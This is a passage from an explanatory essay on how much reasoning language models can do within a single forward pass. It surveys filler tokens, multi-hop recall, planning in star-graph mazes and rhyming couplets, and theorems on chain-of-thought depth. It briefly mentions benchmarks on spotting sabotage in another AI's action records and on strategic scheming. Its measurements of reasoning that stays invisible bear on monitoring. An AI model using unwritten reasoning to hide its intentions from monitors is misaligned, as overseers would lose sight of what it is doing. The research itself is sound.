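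This seems to conflict with the theory. The model doesn't write the numbers itself, so they can't carry a result from a late layer back to an early one, as a step written by the model would. Like any longer prompt, filler adds width but no depth, so a model with a fixed number of layers remains in TC0 as long as the number of filler tokens grows only polynomially with the input length.

But extra width can make up for a lack of depth when a problem allows a more parallel method. In the Tesla question, one position could work out the age while others looked up the elements for many possible ages. The last token would then only need to pick the matching element. Merrill and Sabharwal's method for finding a path through a network also uses width in place of depth, since it needs few layers but a very large number of blank tokens as working space.

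Whether models use filler in this way is unknown. Repeating the question several times helps about as much as counting, and repetition has a simpler possible explanation. A language model reads from left to right, so it processes "What element has the atomic number" before it has seen "Tesla". In the second copy, every token can draw on the whole question, so the model can begin both look-ups with more of the relevant information. Extra positions may also give it several attempts at recalling the same fact.

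The improvement seems to come from the filler tokens themselves, rather than from the prompt encouraging the model by announcing "extra space". On maths problems, changing how the prompt described the filler made almost no difference to Claude Opus 4.5's score.

Developers can also train a model to use a blank token called a pause token. In 2023, Sachin Goyal and colleagues found that pause tokens helped a one-billion-parameter model mainly when it had seen them in both pretraining and fine-tuning. The newer models benefit from a plain count, though nobody outside the companies knows of any training aimed at this.

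The gains from filler tokens level off. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an online post from September 2026, measured the effect on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released that month. ("No-CoT" means without a chain of thought.) The model solved 77% of a set of competition maths problems without filler. Adding 100 filler tokens raised the score by about 10 percentage points, 500 raised it by 12, and 1,000 raised it by no more than 500 did. On a hashing test, which the post classes as requiring serial reasoning, the model scored 20%, and 1,000 filler tokens added less than 5 points. On a test of numerical questions about strategic scheming, ten filler tokens lowered the score by 14 points.

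### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra can chain together more facts than the models of January 2026. It was compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, on 24 newly written prompts from September. Four of the questions form a series. The shortest starts from Belgrade. The model has to recall which inventor gave the city's airport its name, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Each of the others replaces the starting point with a description that takes one more step to work out.

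| Starting point | Steps | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 30% | 100% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 4 | 0% | 70% |
| The same capital, via the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 4% | 62% |
| The same capital, via Albert Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 0% | 20% |

The percentages come from asking each question 20 or 50 times, and OpenAI's software reported no reasoning tokens in any run. Because each row is a single question, the table gives only a rough idea of how many facts the model can chain together. The last row is still striking, because adding a well-known fact, Einstein's birthplace, cut the score by two thirds.

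Astra can chain more facts when they are in the prompt. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra answered all 1,000 questions correctly in a look-up test with chains of up to ten hops, where GPT-5.5 had scored 63%. Astra can therefore do ten dependent look-ups in its computation for one token, although it usually fails when it has to recall and chain six facts.

Astra may not be a standard transformer, however. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a commentary from shortly before the release, discusses a report by the news site The Information that the model is a looped transformer, one that repeats some of its layers. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI responded that the depth of the company's current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, depth alone is unlikely to explain why Astra succeeds on four or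 five hops when GPT-4 failed on two.

Looping could still help a model that identifies the capital in a late layer, because running its earlier layers again would let it use the facts stored there, much as in the back-patching experiment. This would explain why Astra recalls longer chains without being much deeper. However, outsiders cannot inspect the model to test this hypothesis, and better training may explain the improvement just as well.

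Other researchers have measured latent reasoning by how long a task takes a person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A December 2025 estimate put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 3.5 minutes for maths problems without written steps. The estimate for GPT-5.5, across a wider range of tasks, was 3 minutes, with an uncertainty range from under one minute to about an hour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models. It cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which suggest that the horizon has increased roughly tenfold. The institute itself estimates a horizon of 30 minutes, based on maths alone.

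The wider estimate for Astra is 8 minutes to an hour, but its upper end depends on an assumption. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and there were too few long tasks to show where it starts to fail. Fitting a curve to the short-answer results gave a horizon of two and a half hours. When the testers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them, the estimate fell to 19 minutes. A reader commenting on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* objected that nothing in the data justified the zeros, and that Astra might well solve half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. The reader would conclude only that the horizon, if Astra has one, is probably above 8 minutes.

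Human time is a poor measure of serial steps. A person may need half an hour for a maths problem because it involves long calculations that a model can do in parallel, or because they don't know a theorem that the model has memorized. On individual benchmarks, Astra's horizon ranged from about 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle in which each entry constrains the others, to more than two hours for spotting sabotage in the records of another AI system's actions. Someone who knew all the facts could answer the Einstein question in under two minutes, but Astra got it wrong four times out of five.

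## Do models plan ahead before they write?

A question like the one about Tesla gives its steps in order, so each fact leads to the next. But in planning, the right first step depends on where the later steps lead. A model that has to name the first step immediately must look ahead within its forward pass. Some researchers test this with small mazes in which only lookahead reveals the right first move. Others examine a model's activations as it writes verse, to see whether they represent a rhyme word before the model writes the line leading up to it.

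### A maze with one decision

Suppose two subway lines leave station 7. One runs through stations 3 and 12 to station 9, and the other runs through 5 and 1 to station 4. The model receives the six links in random order (12–9, 7–5, 3–12, 1–4, 7–3, 5–1) and must give the route from 7 to 4, which is 7, 5, 1, 4. Researchers call this kind of map a star graph because several branches of equal length spread out from one center.

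At station 7 the model has to choose between 3 and 5, and nothing near station 7 shows which one leads to 4. Both stations have one link onward, both lines are equally long, and the numbers are random and change with every puzzle. The model can follow both lines to see which one reaches 4, or it can start at 4 and work back through 1 and 5 to 7, which is easier because the way back never branches. Either way, it has to trace the line before it writes the first station. A model that cannot do this must guess, and will be right half the time with two branches and a tenth of the time with ten.

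Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced this puzzle in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024). They trained a small transformer from scratch, fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, and trained Mamba, a state-space model. After training on up to 200,000 puzzles, each model could reproduce the answers to those puzzles perfectly, but on new puzzles of the same shape and size it picked the right branch about as often as it would by guessing. According to *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), this was true even with two branches and routes of five stations.

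### The shortcut in next-token training

Bachmann and Nagarajan blame the training method, because two very different architectures failed in the same way. In standard training, called teacher forcing, the model is given the correct earlier tokens of the answer when it predicts each new one. To predict the 1 in the route 7, 5, 1, 4, the model is given 7 and 5, so it only has to find the link that starts at 5. The same look-up gives every later station. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. When they supplied a random first station, nearly all the models followed that line to its end, wherever it led.

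Once a model has learned the cheat, only predicting the first station can train it to look ahead, and a partly correct method gets no credit. A method that traces two links correctly but gets the third wrong ends up at an arbitrary station, so it scores no better than a guess. If a model had ten candidate operations for each step, the correct three-step method would be one of 1,000 combinations, and the correct six-step method one of a million. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to find the method grows exponentially with the number of steps.

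Here the model never learns to predict the first token, which is a different problem from the accumulating errors in LeCun's formula.

Two changes to the training supported the diagnosis. In the first, the models learned to write the route backward from the goal. Even those trained from scratch then solved the puzzle, because they could find each station with a single look-up. In the second, Bachmann and Nagarajan hid the earlier answer tokens, so the model had to predict the whole route from the map alone. This was usually too hard for the models to learn, but they succeeded on some of the easier maps, including on new puzzles. In the one case they examined in detail, the model learned the stations closest to the goal first, so it had apparently found the backward method without being taught it.

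### What the layers can hold and what training finds

A tiny transformer can learn to look much further ahead if it is trained on suitable examples. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer model to name the next step toward a goal in networks of up to 41 points. After training on 883 million examples, spread evenly over puzzles that required looking 1 to 20 steps ahead, the model solved new puzzles almost perfectly at every distance. A model trained instead on ordinary random networks, where the goal is usually only one or two steps away, did poorly even at five steps.

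Saparov and colleagues also worked out how the successful model did this. For each point in the network, it stores the set of points reachable from it. Each layer merges these sets, so the distance covered can double with every layer, and five layers are enough for 20 steps. Merrill and Sabharwal used much the same doubling to prove that a modest number of layers can decide whether a path exists. Their proof shows that suitable parameters exist, and the experiment adds that training can find them.

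Training does not reliably find them, though. As the networks grew, the share of training runs that succeeded fell toward zero, and models with more parameters did not need less training. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial explanation. It proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can handle networks whose farthest points are up to 3^L steps apart, or 27 steps for three layers. Training examples within this range push the model toward the correct algorithm, while larger ones push it toward a shortcut based on how many links each point has. Standard transformers trained without the larger examples also learned the exact algorithm.

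The researchers in these experiments chose examples that made the method easier to learn. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, asked what models learn without such help. They trained each model on star graphs of a single depth, so that it could not learn from easier puzzles first. They trained it to predict only the first station, which rules out the Clever Hans cheat. They count each link between start and goal as one step, so the subway puzzle has three steps.

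| Model | Training | Most steps above chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8-layer transformer | from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B, Qwen3-8B | fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B, GPT-4o | fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | shown examples in the prompt | 7 |

A route of five stations has four steps when counted this way. The puzzles that Bachmann and Nagarajan's models failed may therefore have been just beyond what a small transformer can learn to solve.

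A shortage of layers can't explain the limit, because small transformers with 16 or 32 layers also failed at four steps. The larger models could also carry out plans they could not discover. After training on five-step puzzles, the best of them still beat chance at eight steps, though the results for GPT-4o imply nine. But models trained directly on six-, seven- or eight-step puzzles never did better than guessing. In another experiment, the small transformer first learned to write out the whole route, and the researchers then gradually removed the written steps. It then solved six-step puzzles with two branches in a single pass, twice the depth it had discovered by itself.

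Luck also seems to play a part in discovery. GPT-4o learned to solve five-step puzzles with two, three, five and ten branches, but did no better than guessing on those with four. Qwen3-32B solved only those with four and five. If difficulty alone explained these failures, we would expect the models to fail first on the puzzles with the most branches.

*The Depth Ceiling* attributes the better results of Saparov and colleagues to training on puzzles of different depths, because the model can learn a single step from short puzzles and then only has to repeat it on longer ones. This is plausible, but Saparov and colleagues also used far more data, with 883 million examples, while Xu, Jettkant and Ruis used 100,000 for the small transformer and only 100 for GPT-4o. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis acknowledge that more data might raise the limit, but they consider it unlikely because performance drops so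 abruptly from one depth to the next.

The figure for GPT-5.4 needs the most caution. OpenAI does not let users fine-tune the model, so the researchers switched off its reasoning and put solved examples in the prompt. They also counted a depth as reached if the model beat chance for any number of branches. At six steps, GPT-5.4 chose correctly about 83% of the time with two branches and 42% with ten, far better than guessing but hardly dependable. The tested version dates from March 2026. Since GPT-6 Astra can follow ten dependent look-ups in a prompt, seven steps is probably no longer the limit for the best models.

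When models could write out the route from the goal back to the start, they solved 20-step puzzles, the longest in the experiment, after 20 training updates. The star graph makes this unusually easy because the way back never forks and each written step is one look-up. Saparov and colleagues also trained models to search more complicated graphs step by step in writing. Three layers were enough for every graph size they tried, but the task was still harder to learn on larger graphs.

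### A different training objective

If the training signal is the problem, a richer signal might solve it. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) left the transformer unchanged and added a second training task. A small extra network takes the transformer's final vector at one position, together with the next token, and predicts the final vector at the following position. It can repeat this step on its own predictions to predict vectors several positions ahead. The transformer learns to produce vectors that make these predictions possible, so each vector has to contain what matters for the rest of the text. After training, the transformer can generate text without the extra network.

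Teoh and colleagues used the original setup with 200,000 puzzles. Their method solved close to 100% of star graphs in three sizes, including one with two branches and nine steps. Standard training and methods that predict several future tokens each failed on at least some of the sizes. The researchers had set the extra network to look far enough ahead to reach the goal from the center. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis object that methods of this kind build in knowledge of the solution, such as how many steps it takes, and so do not show what ordinary training would discover.

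The objection is weaker for Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Training the model to look only one position ahead raised its accuracy from 33% to 55%. But the method helped little on general text. For models with 1.3 billion parameters, the average score on eight standard language tests rose from 58.8% to 59.2% at best, and the models became slightly worse at predicting the next word. So next-latent prediction can fix the failure on star graphs, but there is little evidence yet that it would make a large language model a better planner.

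### Rhymes chosen in advance

The second line of a rhyming couplet has to end with a word that both rhymes and makes sense, which is easier if the poet has that word in mind before starting the line. Anthropic researchers studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They expected to find little forethought. The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

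*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) broke the model's activations down into features, components that each correspond roughly to one concept. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of that study. At the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The words before the rhyme also changed, because the comparison with an animal no longer fitted. When the researchers inserted a feature for "green", the model ended the line with that word even though it doesn't rhyme.

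This result refutes the idea that these models choose each word without regard to what comes later. It is consistent with each forward pass depending only on the text so far, because the model computes the vector at the end of the first line from that line alone, and later passes can access it through attention. The result does not show that a pass can do a long search, since recalling a word that rhymes with "grab it" and goes with carrots may take very few serial steps.

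### Finding a plan and showing that the model uses it

Earlier studies of planning mostly relied on probes. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict something, such as an upcoming word, from a language model's activations. If it succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the language model may not use it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, although the task requires no planning. To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the output changes too.

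Hanna and Ameisen say that a model plans only if it meets two conditions. First, an internal representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word, which they call forward planning. Second, the same representation must cause the model to choose earlier words that lead up to it, which they call backward planning. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas". But it would write "is" even without that representation, so this is not backward planning.

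In their simplest test, Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models of several sizes sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" only because the word after it is "accountant". The smallest model always chose "a", and only those with at least 14 billion parameters chose "an" consistently when it was right. Suppressing the features for "accountant" made the correct "an" less likely. Amplifying them fivefold in models that had failed, including the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions, made it much more likely.

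Hanna and Ameisen find the same mechanism in "there is 1 dog left", where the choice between "is" and "are" depends on a sum the model has not yet written down. They offer this as a reply to the objection that the model treats "an accountant" as a single expression and so does no planning. Smaller models could work out such sums but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". The "accountant" feature's direct influence on the probability of "an" explains only part of its effect, because the effect was much weaker when the researchers stopped the feature from acting through the rest of the network.

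With couplets, the same models met the first condition but mostly not the second. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line led the largest models to produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for rhymes without the change. The words before the rhyme also changed, but they did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original words had. The 14-billion-parameter model sometimes prepared a short phrase, such as "in the night".

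### Twenty-three models and the question of location

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler method. To change the rhyme from "sick" to "pain", for example, they averaged the activations at the end of many lines that rhyme with each word, and subtracted the "sick" average from the "pain" average. They then added the difference to the model's activations at the last word of a new first line. They tested this on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Apart from a few that were worst at rhyming, the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced a correct one.

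In a test for backward planning, models had to fill in the missing last word of a couplet's second line without seeing the first line. If the earlier words in the second line had prepared the rhyme, the models should tend to find it again. All 23 models did so more often than chance. Changing the rhyme in advance also changed the words in the middle of the line. Google's Gemma 2 9B had continued a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

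The two papers disagree partly because their tests have different standards. Maar and colleagues count any tendency to lead toward the rhyme as backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen required the changed words to lead to the new rhyme better than the original words did. But they also kept steering the model toward the new rhyme while it chose the last word, which may have hidden a small contribution from the words before that one. Both groups found that planning gets stronger as models get larger. The evidence supports a weak form of backward planning in small open models, well short of composing a whole line around its final word.

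In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the position where models store the rhyme. They trained probes on Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models and found that in the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the vector at the line break. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequencies. Models seem to encode information about a word that far ahead only when a form like the couplet partly determines the word in advance.

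Ma and Rui then replaced the vector at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect, although the probes had also found the rhyme at the line break in these models. Both continued to rely on the last word of the first line instead. Probes alone would have suggested that all three models store a plan at the line break. The 63% figure is imprecise because it comes from only five pairs of prompts, with results between 40% and 90%.

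A failed intervention shows that a model does not use the information at that position, but the model may use a copy elsewhere. Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, so their results do not show whether a planned rhyme affects the words Qwen and Llama write in the middle of the line. Maar and colleagues intervened at the last word of the first line, and their results suggest that it does to some extent in models from both families.

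### Foresight within a chain of thought

A reasoning model could in principle settle on its answer early and then write out steps that lead to it. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answer at each point in a chain of thought, across 12 kinds of task. They studied Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model they had trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning.

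In one task, the model had to determine whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list, and it went through the list one digit at a time. With one digit still to count, the probe predicted the smaller model's answer with 51% accuracy, which is about chance. Once the model had counted the last digit, accuracy rose to 97%. The result for Qwen3-32B was nearly the same. The models also had little information about their upcoming words. Even for the smaller model, which had trained on these tasks, the probe's accuracy generally fell for words further ahead. Probes also couldn't reliably predict how long the reasoning would be, except where the length of the question indicated it.

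On general knowledge questions, the probes did find early signs of the answer, but these were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to respond without written reasoning. Xu, Yu and colleagues conclude that the early signs reflect a rough first impression rather than a plan the model has already worked out.

These results come only from probes, which can miss information stored in a form they cannot decode. The counting result is also weak evidence about the limits of a forward pass, because counting is in TC0 and a transformer could in principle compute the answer in one pass. More likely, the models did not need to compute the answer in advance, because writing out the count would produce it anyway.

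Hanna and Ameisen suggest a similar reason for the weak planning in their experiments. Standard training only slightly penalizes a model that fails to prepare for "accountant", because teacher forcing supplies the correct "an" before the next prediction. They expect more pressure to plan in reinforcement learning, where a model must continue from its own mistakes. But Qwen2.5-7B had undergone reinforcement learning on the counting task, and its answer still became readable only after it had counted the last digit. Rewarding correct answers may do little to encourage planning when a model can reach them by writing out one step at a time.

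## Why does writing out intermediate steps help?

The models that counted digits in a list reached their answer by writing the count down. Each token a model writes becomes input to its first layer, so writing T tokens before answering gives the model T extra passes, each of which can build on the one before.

Each generated token carries little information from the last layer back to the first. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most 17 bits, whereas the vector it came from holds thousands of numbers. A chain of thought therefore works best when a few tokens can record everything the next step needs.

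Tracking shuffled cups is a task of this kind. Suppose the cups start in the order A B C D E.

| Instruction | Order the model writes down |
|---|---|
| Swap the first two cups | B A C D E |
| Move the last cup to the front | E B A C D |
| Swap the first two cups | B E A C D |

Each row depends only on the row above it and one instruction. A list of 1,000 instructions takes 1,000 rows, but no row is harder to compute than the first, so a model with very few layers can handle a list of any length that fits in its context.

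Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on this task. Those that wrote out the running results learned it well, while those that did not mostly guessed. Because a chain also gives a model more to learn from during training, the researchers trained another group to predict the running results without being able to read them back, and this group mostly guessed too. With a chain, even a single-layer transformer could repeatedly square a number and take the remainder.

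The content of the steps matters as well as their number. Li and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which a model wrote as many dots as the tokens needed to solve the problem and did no better than when it answered directly. The model ran just as many passes as it would have writing out the steps, but a dot carries no result from one pass to the next.

### What the theorems guarantee

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied two tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. To keep the numbers small, they used remainders after division by a fixed prime. If the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can give the answers directly for problems of every size. But a transformer of constant size can solve both by writing out the steps, and five layers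 are enough for arithmetic and four for equations. For arithmetic, it does one operation at a time and copies the rest of the expression, so 2 × (3 + 4) − 5 becomes 2 × 7 − 5, then 14 − 5, then 9.

Feng and colleagues extended this to dynamic programming, a method that splits a problem into subproblems and solves them in an order that lets each use earlier results. Their proof requires each subproblem to depend on only a fixed number of earlier ones. Finding the smallest number of edits that turn one word into another meets this requirement.

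Li and colleagues proved more generally that a transformer of constant depth that writes T tokens can reproduce any Boolean circuit with T gates, however deep, if T grows polynomially with the input length. Each token the model writes is the output of one gate. To produce it, attention fetches the gate's two inputs from the prompt or earlier tokens, and the feed-forward network computes the result. The circuit's wiring is stored in the model's position vectors, so the construction needs a different model for each input length.

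*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, an idealized computer that moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Each token records one step of the machine, including what it wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol at the current position, the model adds up all the moves so far to get the position, then looks for the last time the machine wrote there. The number of tokens needed therefore depends on how many steps the machine takes to solve the problem.

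| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC0 |
| proportional to log n | only problems in LOGSPACE |
| proportional to n | every regular language, including the shuffles |
| proportional to n² | also whether a path exists in a network with one-way links |
| any polynomial in n | exactly the problems in P |

The last row gives an upper limit as well as a lower one. An ordinary computer can reproduce t written steps in roughly t² + n² steps of its own, so a chain of polynomial length cannot take a transformer beyond P. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps helps.

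No fixed rate of growth in the number of steps is enough for every problem. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved that transformers with r(n)^(1+ε) steps can solve strictly more problems than those with r(n) steps, for any ε above zero and any r(n) that is at least n. For example, some problems need more than n steps but no more than n^1.01. This result does not depend on a conjecture such as TC0 ≠ NC1.

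These theorems weaken LeCun's argument from depth considerably. Finding the best policy in a Markov decision process is in P, so some transformer can solve it by writing out a polynomial number of steps, even if a single pass is too shallow. (General planning is PSPACE-complete, so a polynomial number of steps would be enough only if P equals PSPACE.) But the proofs set the model's parameters by hand and make idealized assumptions about attention, so they don't show that training would find such a model.

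### The ceiling of a task

He and colleagues turned the question around in September 2026. They asked what a model that has already been trained can do without the content of its chain, regardless of how it was trained. Their answer depends on the task's ceiling, which is the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach:

ceiling = max Pr[C(x) = y(x)]

Here x is a random input, y(x) is the correct answer, and C ranges over all circuits up to a fixed depth and a fixed polynomial size. Without these limits, a circuit could store every answer and the ceiling would always be 100%. A model that runs a constant number of times, say ten, is still a shallow circuit, so the ceiling applies to very short chains as well as immediate answers.

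They distinguish three degrees of seriality.

| Degree | What every shallow circuit does on long inputs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently serial | fails on at least some inputs | A5 shuffles, even if almost every list has at most three that move anything |
| Average-case serial | fails on at least a fixed share of inputs | random lists of S5 shuffles |
| Maximally serial | does no better than guessing | random lists of A5 shuffles |

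In the first example, a circuit can pick out the few shuffles that matter and combine them, so it is almost always right, though it cannot solve every list. With random S5 shuffles, it can count how many consist of an odd number of swaps, which narrows the 120 possible final arrangements to 60, and it has to guess among those. No comparable method helps with A5. All three classifications depend on a slightly stronger version of the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ.

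He and colleagues then prove three theorems. According to the necessity theorem, a model's accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling if someone replaces its chain with text that doesn't depend on the chain, such as filler tokens or a copy of the question. The passes that wrote the original chain then no longer affect the answer, which comes from a single pass over the question and the replacement.

According to the depth theorem, no shallow computation can imitate the chains of a model whose accuracy is above the ceiling. The distance between a shallow circuit's chains and the model's is 0 if the circuit writes each chain as often as the model does, and 1 if they never write the same chain. Averaged over the questions, this distance is at least the model's accuracy minus the ceiling. For a model that gets 90% of random A5 lists right, where the ceiling is 1 in 60, the distance is at least 0.88.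 So no training method can compress the reasoning for such a task into a fixed number of tokens.

According to the locality theorem, once the chain is finished, a shallow circuit can compute the answer from the question and the chain as accurately as the model can, because the model itself produces the answer in one more pass. All other serial work must have happened while the model was writing the chain.

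The proofs are short, and the hard part is finding a task's ceiling. Researchers know the ceiling for the shuffles, assuming the conjecture is true, but not for any ordinary test of mathematics or programming.

### Erasing the chain

He and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to write the running result after each A5 shuffle. With this chain of results, the models solved every list of up to 128 shuffles. When they replaced the chain with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, close to the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models also trained with reinforcement learning scored 71% to 80% with their chains and fell to the same level without them.

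However, accuracy without written steps fell just as far when the order of the shuffles made no difference, although the ceiling for that task is 100%. The researchers had expected accuracy on this easier task to hold up without the chain. The Qwen3 models failed equally on both kinds of shuffle without written steps and did about equally well on both with them. With up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3-32B solved 62% of A5 problems with four shuffles and 60% of the easier kind. A drop in accuracy therefore shows that a model relies on its chain, but not that the task requires one.

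They also found that small models that wrote down only every second result, or fewer, did no better than guessing. The failure must come from training, because four-layer models could track about 30 shuffles without writing anything, so combining two in one pass is well within their capacity.

The team also tested four open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and tested the largest, Qwen3-32B, on two years of AIME, an American high-school competition. They let each model finish its chain of thought, replaced that chain, and forced an immediate answer. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%, and the largest model scored highest after the replacement. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME and 69 points on the 2025 AIME.

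Putting the sentences of the chain in random order changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting the chain did. These results fit the locality theorem, because a finished chain usually states the answer in some sentence, and finding that sentence takes little serial work. Qwen3-32B answered 33% of the 2024 AIME problems correctly when it could keep only the first half of its chain, and that half already contained the answer in 38% of cases.

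These losses probably overstate how much of the mathematics needs written steps. The models had learned to reason before answering, so a page of filler in place of that reasoning was unfamiliar. The losses also depend on the model, since GPT-6 Astra solved 77% of a different set of competition problems without a chain of thought.

### How rewards for answers can teach steps

Reasoning models usually learn from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, as well as from worked solutions. In a common version, the model writes several chains of intermediate steps for the same problem, and a program checks each final answer but not the steps. Training then makes the chains that led to correct answers more likely and the others less likely.

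This works only if some attempts succeed and others fail. He and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning on small models that already solved every shuffle problem. All the attempts earned the same reward, so the training changed nothing. The same happens if every attempt fails.

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, proved that intermediate steps can emerge from outcome-based rewards in a simple case. The prompt lists the links of two separate chains of n points in arbitrary order, followed by a starting point. The model must name the last point of the chain containing that starting point. If the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 differ, a fixed-depth transformer cannot do this reliably in one pass, but a single layer is enough if the model writes out the chain one point at a time.

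A model could earn the full reward without this method, by moving back and forth along the right chain for a long time before reaching the end. Ran-Milo and colleagues show that training still leads to the direct route, provided that the model starts with a slight preference for moving forward and enough of the training problems start near the end of a chain. The training time needed grows only with the square of n, and the trained model also solves problems with longer routes than those in training.

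If every training problem starts far from the end, the model learns almost nothing unless training time grows exponentially with n. An untrained model sometimes jumps to a random point. On a long route it almost certainly does so at least once, and is then equally likely to finish on either chain. The reward is therefore close to a coin toss and reveals very little about whether any particular step was good. On a short route the model may reach the end without a jump, so moving forward noticeably raises the reward. A similar problem arises in the subway maze, where a method that is right for most of the route gets no more reward than a guess.

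The proof covers a one-layer transformer with a simplified form of attention, but an experiment with an ordinary language model supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on systems of arithmetic equations, rewarding only correct answers in the right format, and tested it only on problems of difficulty 15.

| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy on difficulty 15 |
|---|---|
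| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

Training on somewhat easier problems worked far better than training on the kind in the test, though training on only very easy ones also failed. A score of 52.9% is also much better than the theorem's worst case. In a simpler version of the task, a language model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions as following the efficient procedure of tracing the needed variables backward and then computing their values in order.

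### Where written steps help and where they hurt

In a study from August 2026, Kurtulush compared direct answers with written reasoning on five standard tests. The models date from 2024 and are not reasoning models. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH contains competition problems. MMLU and ARC-Challenge are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, and HumanEval asks for short Python functions. Each cell gives the accuracy without written steps, then with them.

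| Test | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1% → 91.1% | 13.8% → 73.6% | 39.9% → 93.8% |
| MATH | 16.8% → 84.3% | 4.7% → 63.3% | 31.9% → 87.3% |
| MMLU | 74.1% → 78.7% | 68.8% → 71.3% | 82.0% → 84.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5% → 90.5% | 82.2% → 85.5% | 94.5% → 95.2% |
| HumanEval | 74.4% → 45.7% | 51.8% → 61.0% | 62.2% → 85.4% |

Writing out steps improved scores greatly in mathematics but very little on the knowledge tests. It also helped more on longer problems. Without written steps, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 54% of GSM8K problems with one calculation and 18% of those with four to six. With written steps, it solved 98% and 92%. The gains were about as large on a version of GSM8K with different names and numbers, so memorized answers do not explain them.

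Kurtulush attributes the pattern to serial depth, but the theorems cannot show that these problems exceed what a single pass can compute. Six calculations should fit into the 64 layers of Qwen-2.5-32B. More likely, the models never learned to do them without writing out the steps, whereas their training text contains many written solutions. The MMLU and ARC results are also hard to interpret, because the models may have seen the questions in training and had little room to improve on ARC.

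Writing out steps clearly hurt performance in only one case in the study, lowering Qwen-2.5-7B's score on HumanEval by 29 points, and Kurtulush has no explanation for the drop. The "direct" condition there allowed 256 tokens, enough to write a function, so the test compared writing code immediately with explaining it first. Kurtulush had predicted that written steps would also hurt on MMLU and ARC, but they did not.

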